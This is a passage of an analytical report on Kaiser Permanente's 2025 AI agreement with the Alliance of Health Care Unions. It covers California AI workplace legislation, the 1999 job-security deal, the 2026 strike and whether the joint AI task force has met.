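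The protection for clinical judgment fits the nurses' complaints better. The Markup reported in July that the bill would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding automated recommendations, and would require health care employers to give their staff an inventory of automated systems every year. If the signed law kept the inventory requirement, Kaiser will have to give its workers much of the list it would not give journalists.

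The ban on predicting emotions would be the strongest barrier to bringing back the 2024 tool. But it protects only employees, so software that analyzed only the patient's voice might remain legal. None of these measures, as reported, limits the length of a call or guarantees a break after a difficult one. The nurses would have to win those protections in their contract.

Earlier versions had already failed because employers objected. Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. *California governor vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, an article by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, reports that he found the bill too broad and thought it duplicated existing rules and could harm business. That bill also covered scheduling, and it would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to evaluate them. This notice would have helped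 the call center nurses more, because it would have applied to their monthly score as well as to discipline.

Another bill with similar aims, Assembly Bill 1018, failed for the third year in a row in 2025. Kaiser was among the companies that opposed it. The objection that such rules burden employers is somewhat persuasive for a business that would have to add a reviewer to every decision, but less so for Kaiser, which says that humans already oversee its call center tools.

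The narrower wording of SB 947 may have persuaded Newsom to sign it, but political pressure may have helped too. Labor leaders from California and other states with early Democratic primaries had publicly told him that he needed to pass laws protecting workers from AI if he wanted to be president.

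## The agreement on AI between Kaiser and the Alliance

In June 2026, Kaiser offered its therapists an advisory committee on AI and compared it with committees it had already negotiated with its partnership unions. The best documented of these is the task force in its AI agreement with the Alliance, which negotiators for the two sides approved in August 2025. The agreement gives workers several ways to influence how Kaiser uses AI but obliges Kaiser to do very little.

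Most public information about the talks comes from a case study that Thomas Kochan, an emeritus professor at MIT, and colleagues published in July 2026. Kochan has studied Kaiser's relations with its unions since 1997. He advised the Alliance's leaders on AI in the fall of 2024 and gave the same advice to a joint committee of Kaiser and the Alliance that December. He suggested setting up a subgroup on AI, which they did, and involving workers in every phase of an AI project, which became the main point of dispute.

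During bargaining, Kochan and his co-authors were there to observe, not advise, though Kochan repeated his presentation to the subgroup at both sides' request. They could attend the union side's private meetings but not management's. They agreed to let Kaiser and the Alliance review a draft and suggest changes. The Worker Empowerment Research Fund, the Omidyar Network and two MIT bodies funded the study. It is a valuable record of the talks, but Kochan is not a neutral judge of the agreement, because it follows much of his advice.

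### A partnership that grew out of strikes

In the mid-1990s Kaiser faced tough competition and a series of strikes. The head of the federal mediation service brought Kaiser's chief executive and union leaders together in late 1995, and in 1997 they signed a partnership agreement. It gave the unions a part in decisions that American employers usually make alone. In 2018 the partnership unions split into the Alliance and the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which now bargain separately.

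Kaiser and these unions have often used interest-based bargaining. In ordinary bargaining, each side makes a demand and they haggle toward a compromise. In interest-based bargaining, each side explains why it wants something, and they look for a solution that serves both. The facilitators at Kaiser used the example of two people who want the same orange. If one wants the juice and the other wants the peel, both can get what they need, but they will discover this only if they talk about their reasons. The method is less useful when both sides want the same thing, as is roughly the case with wages.

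In February 2025, about 300 Alliance leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a joint conference to prepare for that year's negotiations. Unions and employers normally prepare separately. At two workshops on AI, some participants feared that it would take their jobs, some said they were already using it in their work, and others wanted to know how they could influence the tools they expected to be given later.

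The AI subgroup had 17 members from each side and two facilitators. It met six times between May and August, for two or three days at a time, and spent more than 150 hours on the subject. Members heard from Kaiser's vice president of AI, a psychologist who studies how AI affects people's work, and a surgeon who had helped introduce surgical robots. They also used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort their ideas. One small group had a program write a poem with the line "Let AI elevate, not replace," though the agreement does not promise this.

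Few of the managers in the subgroup decided what technology Kaiser buys, and some union members wondered who did. Interest-based bargaining could not fix this weakness. Some managers also told the researchers privately that they saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees. They didn't say so openly in the talks, although this kind of bargaining depends on people stating their real reasons.

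### How early is early involvement?

The two sides agreed that workers should have a say in new technology, but disagreed about when. Union members wanted to be involved from "inception," when someone first defines a problem and considers how to solve it. Managers accepted the value of early involvement in principle, but sometimes said the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, by which time Kaiser would usually have chosen a product.

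Managers argued that purchases often involve confidential information and specialized knowledge, and that Kaiser had to move quickly. Union members replied that delays came from leaving workers out, because Kaiser then had to fix tools that didn't suit the work. Both could be right about different purchases. A nurse may add little to a negotiation over data storage, but she would probably notice at once if a program required information that nobody on her ward collects.

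One manager made the stronger objection that ideas and pilot projects start in many places at Kaiser, so a promise to involve workers at "inception" could lead to endless grievances over when a project had begun. The word does have this problem, but a contract could instead name an event with a date, such as the day Kaiser asks companies for bids. The final text names no such event. It says that employee input will be part of the life of a technology, which "may include" stages from identifying the problem to evaluating the result.

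Union members also repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already uses, and managers repeatedly said this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to Kaiser's decentralized purchasing. If Kaiser can't easily list its current tools, it will also have trouble telling its unions about new ones in time.

The two sides also argued about workers who disagree with an AI recommendation. Managers said that licensed professionals already had the legal authority to override one. But the Alliance also represents many workers without licenses, and its members wanted those workers' judgment protected too. The negotiators agreed that AI "shall" complement both "clinical judgment" and "professional practice." The second phrase was meant to cover workers without licenses.

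### What the text requires

The preamble to *AI and Technology* (2025), the agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, makes three commitments. Under "relational care," AI is a tool to improve care and work, and human contact remains essential. "Employee voice" promises workers a part in adopting technology. "Ethical use" covers bias, transparency and accountability.

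The agreement relies on a national task force and more than 3,500 unit-based teams. The task force has five union and five management members, who discuss technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. In the unit-based teams, which have existed since 2005, workers and managers from the same department, often with a doctor, meet regularly to improve how the department runs. The teams are now supposed to get training in innovation and a better version of the database that tracks their projects, so that a team in Oregon can see what one in San Diego has tried.

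| Subject | What the agreement provides | How far it binds Kaiser |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of workers | Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice," of new AI that monitors productivity or performance | A clear duty, but only to inform |
| Task force | The parties will set it up within 120 days of ratification | A clear duty, but the task force can only discuss, guide and recommend |
| Unit-based teams | Regional labor-management councils had to assign responsibility for supporting them by April 1, 2026 | A duty that Kaiser shares with the unions |
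| Workers' input | It "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology | Weak, because the text guarantees no particular stage |
| Human judgment | People can evaluate AI and intervene "as appropriate" | Weak, because the text doesn't say who decides what is appropriate |
| Bias and transparency | Avoiding bias and upholding transparency are "essential" | A statement of values |
| Jobs | A reference to earlier agreements | No new promise |

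The unions appear to have wanted the agreement to say more about AI in personnel decisions. A drafting note in the August text shows that negotiators moved the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" from the section on ethical use to a list of topics that the task force "may" discuss.

It is also unclear how a union would enforce the agreement. Kochan and colleagues write that Kaiser and the unions attached it to each local contract. But OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that the AI language would go into a separate Partnership Addendum, while wages, benefits and working conditions would go into local contracts, under which the union could file grievances. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026) describes the same division but doesn't specify where the AI terms belong. The duty to inform unions about monitoring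 should be the easiest to enforce, because the agreement sends disputes over it to the grievance procedures in local contracts.

The addendum covers "permissive" subjects, which an employer may discuss with a union but does not have to bargain over. If Kaiser let the addendum expire, it could generally drop the terms without bargaining first.

### The older promise about jobs

The AI agreement relies mainly on a 1999 deal for job security. The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) commits Kaiser and the partnership unions "to re-deploy, not lay-off," workers whose jobs disappear. Kaiser must look for a comparable job with similar hours, in the same area and at the same pay. If it can offer only a lower-paid one, the worker keeps the old rate for at least a year. The deal had no expiration date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide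 Far-Reaching Job Protections*, and it remains in force under the 2026 settlement.

This is much stronger than anything in the AI agreement, but the commitments do not apply automatically in "extraordinary circumstances," and one of the examples is "technological changes which impact job classifications." Kaiser's own leaders decide whether circumstances are extraordinary. They must then hold a high-level review with the unions, but the text has no provision for what happens if the two sides disagree at that review. If AI made a whole occupation unnecessary, this exception could weaken the workers' protection.

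The deal also protects current workers more than it protects positions, because it expects Kaiser to cut positions through attrition. A worker with a family to support would still much rather have this promise than a seat on a committee. Kochan and colleagues noticed that the subgroup said little about job security, and they think this was because the 1999 deal already covered it.

The therapists' union, NUHW, is outside the partnership. In its June message, Kaiser offered the therapists an advisory committee like the Alliance's but did not mention a promise to redeploy them, which is the part of the Alliance's arrangement that protects jobs.

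### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a company offers Kaiser a program that answers routine questions about prescriptions, and Kaiser considers using it in Southern California and Hawaii. Suppose also that 100 full-time workers from Alliance unions in those regions spend a fifth of their time on such questions. The program could then do the work of 20 full-time workers.

If the idea had come from a unit-based team, workers would have helped define the problem. The team might have found that most of the questions came from one confusing label, which would be cheaper to fix. Instead, a salesperson went straight to an executive, and nothing in the agreement clearly requires Kaiser to consult a worker before the executive decides to buy the product.

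The program affects two markets, so it falls within the task force's scope. Kaiser should tell the task force about the planned rollout, but could do so after signing the contract. If Kaiser were buying the program for Hawaii alone, the task force would discuss it only if the members agreed it was significant enough.

The task force has five union members and five managers, and the agreement has no rule for breaking a tie. If the union members recommended that a pharmacist check every answer about drug interactions and the managers objected, the task force would have no recommendation to make. If the managers agreed and were senior enough, Kaiser would probably listen, though it could reject even a unanimous recommendation.

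Local unions would still have their ordinary rights to notice and to bargaining over the program's effects before it went live. The agreement says that discussion at the task force "does not supplant" these rights. If the program also used AI to measure how many questions each worker answered per hour, Kaiser would have to inform the union of that too.

Kaiser might then use the spare time to shorten queues at the pharmacy. If it decided to cut the 20 jobs, it would normally have to find other work for the people in them. It could also wait for workers to leave. If 10 of the 100 left each year, Kaiser could cut all 20 jobs in two years without displacing anyone.

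### The strike of January and February 2026

Kaiser and the Alliance finished the AI agreement by August 22, 2025, but could not agree on pay. Alliance workers struck for five days in October. In its petition *We will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, the Alliance of Health Care Unions said that Kaiser "walked away" from national bargaining on December 15. According to Kaiser's account, *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026), Kaiser moved the unresolved issues to local talks in January, and this "helped break the gridlock."

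On January 26, 2026, about 31,000 members of UNAC/UHCP began an open-ended strike at Kaiser hospitals and clinics in California and Hawaii. They wanted better pay and staffing and faster access to care for patients, and they accused Kaiser of refusing to bargain in good faith. The partnership was supposed to give workers a voice, but Truc Le, a nurse anesthetist on strike in Sacramento, said "we're asking for autonomy and a voice" in KQED's *Kaiser Permanente Strike Enters Third Week as Talks Stall* (2026). Kaiser said that the union's pay demands were unsustainable and would raise premiums, and that it met all staffing requirements.

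More than 3,000 pharmacy and laboratory workers from another union joined the strike on February 9, according to a news summary in KFF Health News' *As Kaiser Strike Gains Steam, New York Nurses Vote Whether To End* (2026). UNAC/UHCP ended its strike, citing "significant movement" in the talks, and its members returned to work on February 24. That day Kaiser announced that the union had accepted raises of 21.5% over four years, which Kaiser had been offering since October.

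The strike therefore did not improve the main pay offer, though the union says it won better terms on staffing. Under a new rule for nurses in Southern California, for example, hospitals may no longer count charge nurses and break relief nurses toward the required nurse-to-patient ratios. *Kaiser Health Care Professionals Ratify New Contracts, Winning Vital Patient Safety Protections* (2026), UNAC/UHCP's announcement of the results, does not mention AI.

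The strike showed that the AI agreement could do little for the wider relationship between Kaiser and the Alliance. Months of discussion about technology did not stop the two sides from fighting over money, and the fight delayed the AI agreement because the deadline for creating the task force depended on ratification of the contracts. But the strike was not about AI, so it doesn't show that the agreement failed.

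The settlement may also make it harder for the unions to win stronger terms on AI. Kochan and colleagues believe that no single union could have won the agreement alone. But all future bargaining on mandatory subjects such as pay and subcontracting takes place locally under Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a March memorandum for unions in Oregon and Hawaii. OFNHP said the structure was identical across the Alliance. If so, unions that want binding rules on layoffs or monitoring may have to win them one contract at a time, though OFNHP says they will keep coordinating.

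### The case for partnership and the case for firm limits

Kochan and colleagues argue that workers know things about their jobs that executives and software companies do not, so involving them early prevents expensive mistakes. They also expect workers to be less afraid of AI if union representatives they trust have helped shape it. Kaiser's history gives this some support. When it introduced electronic medical records, union members trained as "peer advisors" helped colleagues who were struggling with the new system.

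Their optimism depends on the task force including the executives who decide what Kaiser buys, on teams having time and training, and on each region having a group to sort the teams' ideas. Without these groups, the ten members of the task force would receive about 350 proposals a year, or nearly seven a week, even if only one team in ten proposed an AI project each year. The subgroup considered giving the sorting job to the regional labor-management councils but found them too busy and too different from one another, and it left the question to the task force.

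The study ends before anyone had used the agreement, so it cannot show that the agreement works. The study claims that traditional bargaining could not have produced the same result. That may be true of this agreement, but unions have won AI terms in other ways. As the study mentions, Hollywood's actors and writers obtained agreements governing AI in 2023 after two long strikes. Kaiser's southern therapists also won their technology clause through a long strike.

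The executive summary, which the authors drafted with the AI program Claude and then edited, promises workers a "genuine opportunity to influence technology decisions," but the study later says that the preamble "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails." Some unions have described the agreement more generously. The Los Angeles labor federation's *UNAC/UHCP Reaches Tentative Agreement with Kaiser* (2026) lists "essential AI protections" among the gains, and UFCW Local 400 told its members that the AI language would help "safeguard the future of healthcare workers." UNAC/UHCP's own summary, which emphasizes workers' "voice," is closer to the agreement's text.

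Many in the labor movement want more than a voice. At a March 2026 summit held by the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, participants called for stronger rules, in both laws and contracts, on data privacy, the monitoring of workers and the use of algorithms in personnel decisions. NUHW objected that management could ignore the advice of the committee Kaiser offered it, and that objection applies equally to the Alliance's task force.

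A fixed rule may soon be out of date, as supporters of partnership can fairly argue, and a ban on one kind of software does not help a nurse whose hospital buys another. A union could still negotiate a few firm rules, for example that nobody loses pay because of AI, and leave the choice and design of tools to a joint committee. The Alliance came fairly close to this by combining the task force with the 1999 deal. Closing the exception for technological change would do more for its members' security than adding further principles on AI.

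### Has the task force met?

The 120-day deadline for setting up the task force fell between mid-July and mid-August 2026, depending on which union's ratification counts. In July, Kochan and colleagues described the task force as still to be launched. As of early December, neither Kaiser nor the Alliance appears to have announced the task force's members, a meeting or a recommendation. The task force may have met privately, since the agreement doesn't require it to publish anything.

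There are a few signs of activity elsewhere. In September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) reported that Kaiser was upgrading the database of team projects to make AI pilots visible across the organization. The article also credits the task force with setting Kaiser's AI strategy, a power that the agreement does not give it. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, named Kaiser among health systems where workers shape AI investments and tool design. An example of a purchase that Kaiser changed or dropped because of what workers said would help in judging that claim.

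Kaiser is already using the agreement in its public relations. It says on its webpage *Artificial intelligence* that employees and labor partners "have a voice" in how it uses AI, and it quotes the MIT study's description of a "breakthrough agreement." The page does not mention the study's finding about enforceable guardrails.

Under the March memorandum, Kaiser and the unions were to begin talks within 90 days of ratification on how to "reconstitute" their partnership, and to finish by December 31, 2026, unless they agreed to take longer. The first term of the Partnership Addendum ends the same day. If they can't agree on a new term, the addendum is to last as long as the underlying partnership agreement, so the AI provisions should not lapse automatically at the new year.
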